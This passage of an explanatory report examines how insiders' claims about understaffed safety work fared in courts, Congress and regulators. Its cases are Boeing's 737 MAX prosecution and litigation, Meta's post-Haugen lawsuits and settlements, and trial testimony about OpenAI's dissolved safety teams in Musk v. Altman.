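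O'Connor rejected the plea deal on 5 December 2024, partly because it would have let Boeing veto the government's choice of independent monitor. He later set a trial for 23 June 2025. Boeing and the department signed the non-prosecution agreement 25 days before the trial date, and under it the department would drop the charge. O'Connor cancelled the trial on 2 June in his *Order Granting Joint Motion of the Parties to Terminate Pretrial Deadlines* (2025).

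Boeing again admitted the MCAS facts and acknowledged that they amounted to a crime. It agreed to pay another $243.6 million in penalties and $444.5 million to the families, and to hire a compliance consultant of its own choosing. It also promised to invest at least $455 million in compliance, quality and safety programmes, counting from July 2024, and to send prosecutors proof of its spending at least twice a year. This is an unusually firm commitment on safety resources. But the clause sets no baseline for judging how much of the money Boeing would have spent anyway, and it doesn't require Boeing to publish the proof.

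The department still needed O'Connor's permission to drop the charge. He gave it on 6 November 2025, though he disagreed with dropping it. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious", because prosecutors held a confession signed by Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer. He also agreed with the families that the deal failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. But under appeal court precedent he could refuse only if prosecutors had acted in bad faith, given no adequate reasons or neglected the victims' rights. Even a refusal might not have led to a trial, because the department had agreed not to prosecute Boeing whichever way he ruled.

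The families appealed, and on 31 March 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled against them in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). The judges held that the challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because that agreement no longer bound anyone, and that the court had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. In May the court declined to rehear the case, according to *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026). By then, more than seven years after the Lion Air crash, no jury had considered the charge against Boeing.

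### The shareholders' case against the board

Boeing's shareholders filed a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. Many such suits fail early because shareholders must set out specific facts showing that the board can't fairly decide whether to sue its own members, and must do so before discovery gives them access to the company's files.

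Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders inspect a company's records before they sue. A shareholder first sends the company a sworn written demand stating a proper purpose, such as investigating possible mismanagement. The company has five business days to respond. If it refuses, the shareholder can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to order an inspection. A shareholder investigating wrongdoing must show a credible basis for suspecting it, which requires some evidence but far less than proof. The company usually insists on confidentiality before handing anything over. The shareholder can't question witnesses at this stage, but can use the documents to write a much more detailed complaint.

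Boeing's shareholders obtained about 630,000 pages this way, more than the company gave the House committee. Gaps in the board's records also mattered. If minutes and presentations over several years hardly mention safety, a judge can reasonably infer that directors hardly discussed it. The law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) therefore advised other companies' directors to document their safety oversight in a form they could show to shareholders.

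On 7 September 2021, in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery let shareholders' central claim against Boeing's directors go ahead. Under Delaware law, directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company's most important risks, or if they knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. The shareholders alleged that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, didn't regularly discuss the subject and had no channel for employees' safety complaints to reach it. They also alleged that the directors treated the Lion Air crash as a public relations problem rather than a reason to investigate the plane.

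Zurn assumed the shareholders' factual allegations were true and drew reasonable inferences in their favour, as judges usually do when deciding a motion to dismiss. On that basis, she concluded that a majority of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability, but she did not find that the allegations were true. They were stronger than most because they drew on Boeing's own records. But minutes can omit conversations, and no director had yet had to testify about what the board knew.

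The parties announced a settlement about two months later, so the case never went to trial. The settlement was for $237.5 million, which JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million* called a "staggering" sum. The directors' insurers paid it to Boeing, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing. Boeing also agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience and to create an ombudsperson programme for employees' concerns. These changes were useful, but they don't establish what the previous board had done.

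A shareholder would find it harder to gather the same evidence today. In March 2025 Delaware amended section 220 to limit inspection, in most cases, to a list of formal records, including board and committee minutes, materials given to the board in connection with its decisions, annual financial statements and questionnaires about directors' independence. The shareholder's demand must describe its purpose and the records sought with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. If a company has no minutes, a judge can order it to produce the nearest equivalent. To get anything else, such as emails, the shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary.

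Minutes could still show that a board never discussed safety, so a claim like the one against Boeing's directors remains possible. The amendment has a greater effect on claims about what happened below the board, because companies generally don't have to hand over staffing plans, overtime records or employees' warnings unless somebody put them before the board. A company that left its safety team short of resources without telling its directors might have to hand over very little.

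### John Barnett's retaliation complaint

Barnett had been a quality manager at Boeing's 787 factory in North Charleston, South Carolina. According to WeMoral's *John Barnett*, he told managers and the FAA about loose metal shavings, failing oxygen masks and undocumented defects. He left Boeing in 2017 and alleged that the company had harassed him and pushed him into early retirement.

In January of that year he filed a retaliation complaint under AIR21, an aviation law passed in 2000. FordHarrison's *Airline Industry Alert* (2019) explains that the law forbids discrimination against people who report "an alleged violation" of federal aviation safety standards. To be protected, the person reporting needs only a reasonable belief that something was wrong.

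The complaint goes first to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department. Investigators ask whether the worker's report contributed to the punishment. If it did, the employer can still win with clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway. Either side can then take the case to an administrative law judge in the department, who allows discovery and holds a full hearing.

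OSHA can order a fired employee reinstated without having to establish that the safety problem they reported was real, as a case against JetBlue shows. In 2015, a passenger pointed out a perceived safety violation, and a flight attendant left the plane to telephone a supervisor about it. JetBlue fired the attendant, partly for making the call. OSHA concluded that the attendant's protected activity had contributed to the firing and ordered JetBlue to reinstate the attendant.

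OSHA took until 2020 to decide Barnett's complaint. It found that Boeing had not violated his protections, and Barnett sought a hearing. His *First Amended Complaint*, which a travel-news site published in March 2024, alleges "wrongful retaliation". Boeing asked the judge to dismiss the case for failing to state a retaliation claim, but it went on to discovery.

Barnett testified for 12 hours in his deposition, according to Fortune's *The Boeing whistleblower testified for 12 hours before his suicide* (2024). He died by suicide on 9 March 2024, before the questioning was finished. By then, more than seven years after he complained, there had been no hearing. Whistleblower Network News' *Boeing Whistleblower's Family Files Wrongful Death Lawsuit* reports that advocates blamed the delay on understaffing and a lack of resources at the department. Some other whistleblower laws let a worker move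 a stalled complaint to federal court, but AIR21 did not.

Barnett's family sued Boeing for wrongful death in 2025 and settled the same year. The court documents gave no details of the settlement, according to AirlineGeeks' *Boeing Whistleblower Wrongful Death Lawsuit Ends in Settlement*, though WeMoral says later papers showed a figure of $50,000. The amount is not reliable evidence of whether Boeing mistreated Barnett.

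After Barnett's death, Boeing said its engineers had analysed the issues he raised and found they "did not affect airplane safety". OSHA's decision doesn't support that statement, because OSHA was deciding how Boeing had treated Barnett. A full hearing might not have tested it either, since Barnett could have won or lost whether or not the parts he worried about were defective. The FAA was better placed to check his claims and confirmed some of them, finding in 2017 that the factory had lost track of at least 53 faulty parts.

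### Why so few cases end in findings

Companies have good reasons to settle whether or not the insider is right. Trials are expensive, and executives have to testify. American courts also sometimes bar a defendant from contesting an issue it lost in an earlier case, so one adverse finding may help many other plaintiffs. Plaintiffs have reasons to prefer certain money to a verdict that might go against them or come years later. Neither side has to establish publicly whether the insider's claim was true, and a judge who approves a settlement generally considers whether it is fair to the people it binds, not which side was telling the truth.

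Confidentiality also keeps outsiders from checking insiders' claims themselves. Judges often issue protective orders that limit who may see documents from discovery, and companies ask shareholders to agree to confidentiality before inspecting records under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. The public learned what was in Boeing's 630,000 pages mainly from the passages that the shareholders and Vice Chancellor Zurn quoted. Parties to a settled case commonly have to return or destroy the documents they received, so a journalist or another employee with the same complaint has to gather the evidence again.

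A judge can decide only what the case requires, even if he has the evidence and wants to say more. Judge O'Connor thought the government's deal with Boeing endangered passengers, but the legal question before him was whether prosecutors had acted in good faith.

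## Facebook before Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the courts

Boeing's critics could point to two crashes, and a federal agency already had inspectors in the company's factories. Facebook's critics blamed the company, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, for harms spread across millions of users, from teenagers' eating disorders to political violence. Nobody could reconstruct those harms the way an accident board reconstructs a crash. No federal agency licensed social networks or inspected how they ranked posts. The Federal Trade Commission enforced a privacy order against Facebook, but the order didn't cover most of what insiders complained about.

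Frances Haugen, a product manager, copied tens of thousands of pages from Facebook's internal network before leaving in May 2021. Unusually, this meant the documents were outside the company's control before Congress, a regulator or a court had asked for them. The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on them on 13 September. Haugen's lawyers also took them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, and gave redacted copies to Congress.

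### Haugen's documents as evidence

Haugen made two main claims about how Facebook resourced safety work. She said that the company dissolved her civic integrity team, which worked on election misinformation, soon after the 2020 election. She also said that it consistently understaffed other teams, including those working against espionage and terrorism. She said that her last team, which worked on counter-espionage, could handle only about a third of the cases it knew of.

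Facebook replied that it had merged the civic integrity team into a larger one to extend its work. It also said that 40,000 people worked on safety and security, and that it had spent more than $13 billion in this area since 2016. None of this contradicts Haugen, because a company can employ 40,000 people, many of them contractors who review posts, and still have a counter-espionage team that is far too small. To settle the dispute about civic integrity, Congress, the SEC or a court would have needed to know who was on the team and what each member worked on before and after the merger.

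According to the New York Times, one leaked document showed that 87% of the time Facebook budgeted for classifying misinformation went to the United States, although most of its users lived elsewhere. Facebook said the figure was incomplete because it omitted outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked in other countries. That objection could be fair, but outsiders couldn't recalculate the percentage because the document didn't include the fact-checkers' hours.

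Facebook said that Haugen and the press had chosen the documents selectively and misread them, but it didn't claim that they were fake. Any insider who copies documents can be accused of selecting them, because they choose what to copy and can copy only what their job lets them open. Haugen could copy a researcher's presentation, but she couldn't demand the payroll or question the executive who had rejected a request for more staff. Some of the documents contained only employees' opinions, so they were themselves insider claims.

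The documents were much stronger evidence of what the company's researchers had told their colleagues. Nobody had written them for a lawsuit or a hearing, and Facebook could not quietly withhold them.

### Congress hears the insiders

In August 2021, before the first story appeared, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking for its research on young people's mental health. Facebook sent six pages that included none of its studies, and told the senators it kept such research confidential to encourage frank discussion. The letter failed to get the research, some of which the senators could read in a newspaper a month later.

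Blumenthal chaired the Senate Commerce Committee's consumer protection subcommittee, and Blackburn was its senior Republican. On 30 September they questioned Antigone Davis, Facebook's global head of safety. The company had released two of the research presentations the day before, with its own notes on how to interpret them. Haugen testified under oath on 5 October, 22 days after the first story.

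She told the senators that Facebook's trouble hiring led it to understaff projects, which led to scandals that made hiring even harder. Facebook answered that she had worked there for less than two years, had managed nobody and had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives. That is a reasonable objection to her account of executives' motives, but it has little bearing on how many cases her own team could handle, which she was in a good position to know.

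The subcommittee could have tried to settle the point by obtaining staffing records, but the Commerce Committee doesn't appear to have subpoenaed any from Facebook or published a report on whether Haugen was right. It was more interested in legislation. In July 2024 the Senate passed a children's online safety bill 91 to 3, but the House didn't pass it before that Congress ended.

The House committee investigating the attack on the Capitol came closer when it subpoenaed Meta in January 2022, after complaining that the company had not produced material it wanted. The committee said that public accounts of the civic integrity team indicated that Facebook held documents critical to its investigation. But its final report in December 2022 gave little space to social media companies, and a longer staff memo about them reached the public only through a leak. A committee with a bigger subject to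 cover may not reach a finding on a resourcing claim, even if it has subpoenaed relevant documents.

More insiders testified. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned to Instagram as a consultant, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in November 2023 that executives had not acted on his warnings about teenagers' experiences. In April 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, testified about Facebook's dealings with China. Meta called her testimony divorced from reality. That September two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified that Meta's lawyers had restricted or suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta called the allegations nonsense and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022.

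The researchers were complaining about what lawyers did to particular studies, so the number 180 doesn't refute them. A committee could have compared the drafts of those studies with the final versions. As with Sam Salehpour's claims about Boeing, the senators put sworn allegations on the record but don't appear to have published a conclusion about them.

### Turning a safety claim into a claim about investors

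Haugen's lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC. A public company may not make a false statement that a reasonable investor would consider important, or make a statement misleading by leaving out a fact. The SEC enforces this rule but has no authority over whether a social network is safe or has enough safety staff, so a whistleblower has to pair a public statement by the company with an internal record that seems to contradict it.

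Facebook often said that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems found about 97% before any user reported it. According to an estimate in an internal document, the company took action on as little as 3 to 5% of the hate speech on Facebook. Both figures could be right, because the first is a share of the hate speech Facebook removed and the second is a share of all hate speech on the site. The SEC would have had to decide whether giving investors the first figure without the second was misleading. Facebook argued that the best measure was how often users saw hate speech, which it said was rare and declining.

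This approach had worked against Facebook before. In 2019 the company paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had told investors its users' data might be misused when it already knew that an outside developer had misused it. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the charges. Because the case was about disclosure, the SEC did not need to decide whether Facebook had spent enough on protecting the data.

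A claim that a team lacks resources can fail this test even if it is true. Understaffing may matter a great deal to the people the team protects but hardly affect the share price. If the company has never said anything specific about the team's size, there may also be no statement to call misleading. Haugen's complaints were stronger where she could quote executives than where she could only say that a team needed more people.

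To check a claim, SEC staff can ask for records informally. Once the commission issues a formal order of investigation, they can also subpoena documents and take sworn testimony. They could have used these powers to get Facebook's headcounts, budgets and hiring requests.

The public would not necessarily hear about an SEC investigation. The agency keeps its investigations confidential by rule, which makes it harder for witnesses to coordinate their accounts and protects companies that turn out to have done nothing wrong. It normally doesn't confirm that an investigation exists or tell whistleblowers what it has found, and if it closes a case without charges, it usually publishes nothing. It can pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects if the penalties exceed $1 million.

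More than five years after Haugen's complaints, the SEC doesn't appear to have taken any public action against Meta over them. Meta told investors that it faced government investigations and requests about a former employee's allegations, and has said it stands by its public disclosures. The lack of public action isn't evidence for either side, because SEC staff may have found the evidence too weak or the statements too unimportant to investors, or may never have investigated most of the complaints.

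### What discovery added

State attorneys general went further because they enforce consumer protection laws and can issue investigative subpoenas. On 18 November 2021, a bipartisan group announced an investigation of Instagram's effects on young people. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, reports that the investigation followed the newspaper stories and that the attorneys general of eight states, including California, Florida and Tennessee, led it. Most of the states sued Meta together in federal court in October 2023, and nine attorneys general filed suits in their own courts.

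Thousands of families and school districts were also suing Meta and other social media companies. The federal cases went to one judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, and many of the California state cases went to another in Los Angeles. Because the cases were consolidated, Meta did not have to produce the same records for every plaintiff, and the plaintiffs' lawyers got much more evidence than any one family could have afforded to gather. New Mexico pursued its own case in Santa Fe.

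Some of the documents produced in discovery date from after Haugen left the company, so she could not have copied them. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites an internal presentation from August 2022 in which Meta reported that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use. It also cites a presentation from June 2023 in which Meta acknowledged that teenagers had worse experiences than adults.

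Older records were just as damaging. A June 2019 document reported that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" (adults who behaved inappropriately towards children) were teenagers. In an October 2020 chat, an employee wrote that a feature suggesting people to follow was responsible for 80% of the rule-breaking connections between adults and minors.

Discovery also produced sworn testimony from Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being. She said in a deposition that when she joined, the company would suspend an account for sexual solicitation only on its 17th violation. Meta responded that it now removes accounts immediately when it suspects human exploitation. A leaked document might have included the number 17, but the deposition let the plaintiffs' lawyers ask her what it meant and let Meta's lawyers question her too.

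The company could also use the process to defend itself. The plaintiffs emphasized a 2020 study that Meta abandoned after people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression and anxiety. Meta said it stopped because the study's method was flawed, a reason readers would have had to guess if only the slides had leaked.

### Fights over privilege and sealing

Researchers at Meta often consulted lawyers, so attorney-client privilege covered some of their records. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., ordered Meta to hand over several of these records. Privilege doesn't protect advice that a client seeks in order to commit or conceal a crime or fraud, and the judge thought there was enough evidence that lawyers had told researchers to block or remove findings about harm to teenagers so as to limit the company's liability. Meta said these were routine conversations with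 lawyers and that nobody had deleted any findings.

The ruling matters for claims like those of Sattizahn and Savage because, if a company could keep research secret simply by sending it through its lawyers, discovery could not reach the suppression an insider alleges. But a judge needs some evidence of wrongdoing before lifting the privilege, and an insider who kept no written records may be unable to supply it.

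Much of the evidence was under seal at first. When the states sued in 2023, they had to black out much of their complaint because it quoted material that Meta considered confidential. A version with far fewer redactions came out about a month later. In it, the states alleged that Meta had received more than 1.1 million reports of Instagram users under 13 since early 2019 and had disabled only a fraction of the accounts. Meta said the complaint relied on selective quotes. In November 2025 another filing made public the deposition about the 17 violations and the plaintiffs' account of the abandoned study.

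In these filings, the plaintiffs' lawyers could choose the most damaging sentence in a document, as a journalist or whistleblower might. At trial, witnesses had to explain the documents in public, so readers could learn more of the context.

### New Mexico's child-safety case

New Mexico sued Meta on 5 December 2023, alleging that the company had misled the public about dangers to children on its platforms. Meta moved the case to federal court. After the case returned to the New Mexico court in Santa Fe, Meta argued that the court had no jurisdiction over it. The judge rejected that argument in June 2024.

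The jury trial ran from 2 February to 24 March 2026. PBS reported that the jurors agreed Meta had made false or misleading statements and had unfairly exploited children's inexperience. The judge instructed them to count how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platforms because they weren't properly informed of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had been. The jurors counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

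Meta's lawyers argued that the company discloses risks and works to remove harmful material, but admitted that some gets through. Meta planned to appeal, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*.

In May the judge, in New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the general public. He ruled on 6 August that they were. He found that the platforms were a substantial contributing factor in a youth mental health crisis in the state, and ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for prevention and treatment. This brought the total to $942 million, according to the state justice department's New Mexico Legislature briefing, *State of New Mexico v. Meta*.

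The findings deserve considerable weight because Meta contested them. Several of its experts testified that scientific studies don't definitively establish that social media harms mental health. The judge thought their approach too restrictive. He accepted an analysis by the state's expert Zachary Ward, who estimated that 21% of New Mexico children with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. But Ward's estimate covers social media in general, and the judge acknowledged that teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more than Meta's platforms, which is partly why he reduced the fund.

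Béjar testified that Instagram was very good at connecting people with their interests, so it would be good at connecting someone interested in little girls with little girls. The judge cited this testimony in the findings alongside Meta's own tests, which is much stronger support than a senator's sympathy. The judge also found that Meta's published reports on harmful content did not adequately disclose the risks to young users. An expert had testified that the reports measure the problems Meta detects rather than how often users experience problems.

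But the judge's findings of fact give no figures for Meta's safety staff or spending. The most relevant passage concerns Meta's reports of suspected child exploitation. Police needed a warrant to read about 75% of the reports concerning New Mexico, because nobody at Meta had looked at them first. A state commander testified that most of the company's reports were "junk tips". The judge did not need to know whether Meta had too few reviewers or had plenty and decided to automate the work, because the burden on the police was the same.

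The remedy does affect staffing, because Meta must have a person review every report of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours of its submission through a new reporting tool. Meta must also file a progress report with the court twice a year. An order like this may be more useful than a minimum headcount, which a company could meet with people who do other work. The judge noted that Meta had improved its protections for teenagers during the litigation, and he adopted many of the company's proposals.

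### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March, a day after the New Mexico verdict, jurors in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube liable for negligence in a case brought by a young woman known as Kaley. She said she had become addicted to their apps as a child and that this had damaged her mental health. The companies pointed to her difficult upbringing and denied that social media is clinically addictive, according to TheWrap. Meta appealed in July, AP (2026) reported.

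This jury had to decide a causal question about one person. The case was the first of many similar ones and was meant to help both sides estimate what the others might be worth, but its verdict doesn't bind the other juries. The jurors also didn't have to decide whether Meta's safety teams were too small, because they could find a design negligent without knowing how many people had worked on it or whether those people had asked for help.

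### The states' trial in Oakland

In June 2026, Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide the states' case without a trial. She found genuine factual disputes about deception, harmful design and what Meta knew about users under 13, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). She also ruled that Meta had not met the notice and consent requirements of the federal children's privacy law, though whether that law applied was still in dispute.

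California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey began trying the case on 18 August. Béjar testified that Meta's internal studies showed young users having harmful experiences at much higher rates than the company acknowledged publicly (Ruwitch, 2026, *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*). The following week the states questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about a feature that nudged teenagers to take a break, and accused him of promoting it in public when very few teenagers used it. Ortutay reported that Mosseri defended Instagram's record.

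The states also confronted another Meta witness with a slide that read "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine", according to the Daily Journal. The witness didn't remember writing it. Jurors never decided whether it reflected company policy or was one employee's careless summary, because the judge received a settlement at six the next morning, 26 August, before Zuckerberg had testified. She approved it the same day, according to MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026).

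*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's office, 2026) lists 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories as participants, but not New Mexico, Texas or Florida. Meta will pay up to about $17 billion over ten years, though Fortune (2026) reported that roughly $5.3 billion depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting similar limits and making matching payments. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Individuals and school districts can continue their own suits.

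The largest case to come out of the 2021 disclosures ended without a verdict, and no one ruled on whether Béjar or Mosseri was right. The public got a week and a half of testimony, more than it got from the Boeing shareholders' settlement.

The settlement may make future claims easier to check. Meta must appoint an independent auditor with "expansive access to information and resources" who can take concerns to the attorneys general. The company must also respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, so an insider's claim that Meta lacks the staff to do this would be measurable. California's announcement says the auditor will report regularly, but it doesn't say the reports will be public.

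### The $25 billion judgment

Another New Mexico case against Meta, filed in 2021, followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm harvested data from millions of Facebook users. The suit also covered the company's statements about hate speech and misinformation, both major subjects in Haugen's documents.

On 25 September 2026 a jury found that 26 of 29 statements by Meta and its leaders were misleading, according to *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026). The jury multiplied the statements by their potential audience in New Mexico to get more than 43 million violations. Judge Francis Mathew calculated that the law would justify a penalty of more than $219 billion, then reduced it to $25 billion on 21 October.

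A finding in Mathew's order comes closest to confirming that Facebook ignored its employees' warnings. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, reports that Mathew found the company kept making promises after its employees had warned that it couldn't keep them. For example, Facebook promised to tell users when apps had misused their data, but notified them about only two apps out of thousands.

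This outcome strongly supports the employees who gave those warnings, because it came after a contested trial and the judge could compare what they wrote with what executives kept saying. It doesn't establish that the company had too few people, because the jurors had to decide only whether the statements were misleading. A company may break a promise because it won't pay for the staff to keep it, or because nobody could have kept it.

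Meta says it is confident of winning on appeal. It argues that the state never showed that any New Mexican had seen the statements or relied on them, and that such a large fine would be unconstitutional. Legal experts told Knauth and Novak Jones that the penalty is vulnerable because of how the state counted violations. An appeal court could cut the penalty on that ground and leave the finding about the warnings in place, or it could overturn the verdict itself. Mathew has not yet decided whether to impose the independent monitor the state wants.

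Most other states settled rather than face an uncertain outcome in court. Meta paid $459 million in the summer of 2026 to resolve cases from 46 states and two territories, according to Hendricks.

### Attaullah Baig and WhatsApp's security staff

A much smaller lawsuit deals most directly with staffing. Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at Meta's messaging service WhatsApp, sued Meta in federal court in September 2025. He alleged that WhatsApp had far too few security engineers for its size, that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data, and that Meta punished and then fired him for reporting such problems to executives, including Zuckerberg.

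Meta said it had dismissed Baig for poor performance and that he was misrepresenting his colleagues' work. It also pointed out that the Labor Department had rejected his initial complaint. Baig brought his claim under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects employees of public companies who report suspected securities fraud. Unlike the aviation law in John Barnett's case, it lets employees move a stalled complaint to federal court.

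Baig therefore had to present a security problem as a problem for shareholders, as Haugen did in her complaints to the SEC. He argued that WhatsApp's weaknesses violated Meta's privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission and that the company was concealing this from investors.

Baig's staffing claim should be fairly easy to test. Discovery could produce organisation charts, requests for new engineers and the replies to them, and the access logs would show how many employees could open users' data. The parties would still have to agree on who counted as a security engineer. But as in other retaliation cases, Baig could win or lose without a ruling on whether his team was too small.

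As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether WhatsApp had enough security staff, and it is unclear how far discovery in the case has gone.

### How long it took

The Wall Street Journal's first story, published on 13 September 2021, is the best starting point for measuring how long each result took, though an imperfect one for the $25 billion case, which also concerned earlier events.

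| Result | Date | Days from first story | Meta's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haugen testifies to the Senate | 5 October 2021 | 22 | She had no part in executives' decisions |
| Most states sue | 24 October 2023 | 771 | The complaint quotes documents selectively |
| New Mexico child-safety verdict | 24 March 2026 | 1,653 | It discloses risks; plans to appeal |
| Los Angeles verdict | 25 March 2026 | 1,654 | Kaley's problems had other causes; has appealed |
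| New Mexico nuisance ruling | 6 August 2026 | 1,788 | Studies don't prove that social media causes the harm |
| Settlement with 47 states | 26 August 2026 | 1,808 | No admission of wrongdoing |
| New Mexico verdict on misleading statements | 25 September 2026 | 1,838 | The state proved no reliance or harm |
| $25 billion penalty | 21 October 2026 | 1,864 | The fine is unconstitutional; expects to win on appeal |
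| SEC action on Haugen's complaints | None made public | | It stands by its disclosures |

The first finding came more than four and a half years after the first story, over three times as long as the House committee took to publish findings on the 737 MAX after the Lion Air crash. Almost half of those four and a half years passed before New Mexico filed its child-safety suit. The jury reached its verdict 840 days after the filing, and the judge published his findings 975 days after it. The other states settled 1,742 days after announcing their investigation.

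None of these events produced a finding on the size of the civic integrity team or the counter-espionage team. Appeals could also reopen some of the juries' decisions. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects an appeal against the $25 billion judgment to take three or four years.

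## Sworn testimony about OpenAI's safety teams in Musk v. Altman, 2026

Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the Oakland judge in the federal social media cases, also presided over Musk v. Altman, in which former staff of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, testified about its safety work. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015 and now owned a competitor, xAI, had sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its investor Microsoft. The trial opened on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. More than 20 witnesses testified, and the lawyers introduced hundreds of exhibits, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*.

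Ed Pierson and Frances Haugen made their claims to Congress without facing questions from the companies' lawyers. Witnesses at the Oakland trial testified under oath, and OpenAI's lawyers could cross-examine them.

### What Musk had to prove

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose, and whoever holds the property must use it for that purpose. Musk also claimed unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense.

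OpenAI (2025) asked for judgment without a trial, arguing that Musk had no right to sue, that no trust existed and that some claims were filed too late. Gonzalez Rogers refused in January 2026. Her ruling, FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, shows that safety entered the case indirectly. The founders had agreed that "safety should be a first-class requirement". But Musk said he had attached two conditions to his gifts, that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and that it be open source, and neither concerned safety staffing.

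Safety evidence could still help Musk by suggesting that commercial aims had displaced the charity's mission and that Altman was untrustworthy. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that OpenAI abandoned its commitment to safety after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Jurors could have agreed with Molo without deciding how many safety researchers OpenAI needed.

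Discovery produced strong evidence about the company's structure. In private notes from November 2017, Brockman wrote "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". His reason was that the statement would turn out to be a lie if the founders switched to a for-profit company three months later. A dispute about safety resources would have required different documents.

### Rosie Campbell on the two teams

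Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified on 7 May. She described two teams that dealt with the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks. Her team, AGI Readiness, studied those risks and how to prepare for them. The Superalignment team worked on keeping AI under human control and in line with human values.

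OpenAI dissolved both teams in 2024. Campbell said the company had shifted its focus from research toward products. About half of the AGI Readiness team left instead of taking another job at OpenAI, according to a Business Insider article republished by Sarkari Forms as *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. Campbell left too, because she saw no other role there that would let her do the work she wanted. She thought OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission without that work, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

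Campbell was well placed to know that her team had closed and what her colleagues did next. She was less able to say how much safety work OpenAI did afterwards, because it had offered members of both teams other jobs and some may have continued similar research. The same problem arose when Facebook merged its civic integrity team into a larger one.

On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell about the large amount of computing power that AI development requires, some of which came through deals with Microsoft. She accepted that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". This conceded only part of OpenAI's case, since Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Campbell's answer is also hard to reconcile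 with the complaints from Superalignment, whose researchers wanted much more computing power for safety work.

Campbell also conceded that xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. This makes her more credible, because it hurt the side that had called her. After the directors fired Altman in November 2023, she had signed a letter asking for his return. She explained that she had feared OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

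### The 20 percent pledge

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, it pledged to give the team's work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Later that month, Fortune's Jeremy Kahn, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, reported that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

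This safety resourcing claim should be easier to test than most because OpenAI supplied the 20% figure. The two sides could still disagree about what it meant, since the computing power OpenAI had "secured" by July 2023 might include chips that Microsoft had promised but not yet installed. OpenAI could also say that it had planned to deliver most of the 20% in the later years, but that defence would be weak because it dissolved the team after about ten months. To settle the matter, a forum would need OpenAI's supply contracts from mid-2023, the team's usage logs, and the team's requests for computing power with the replies.

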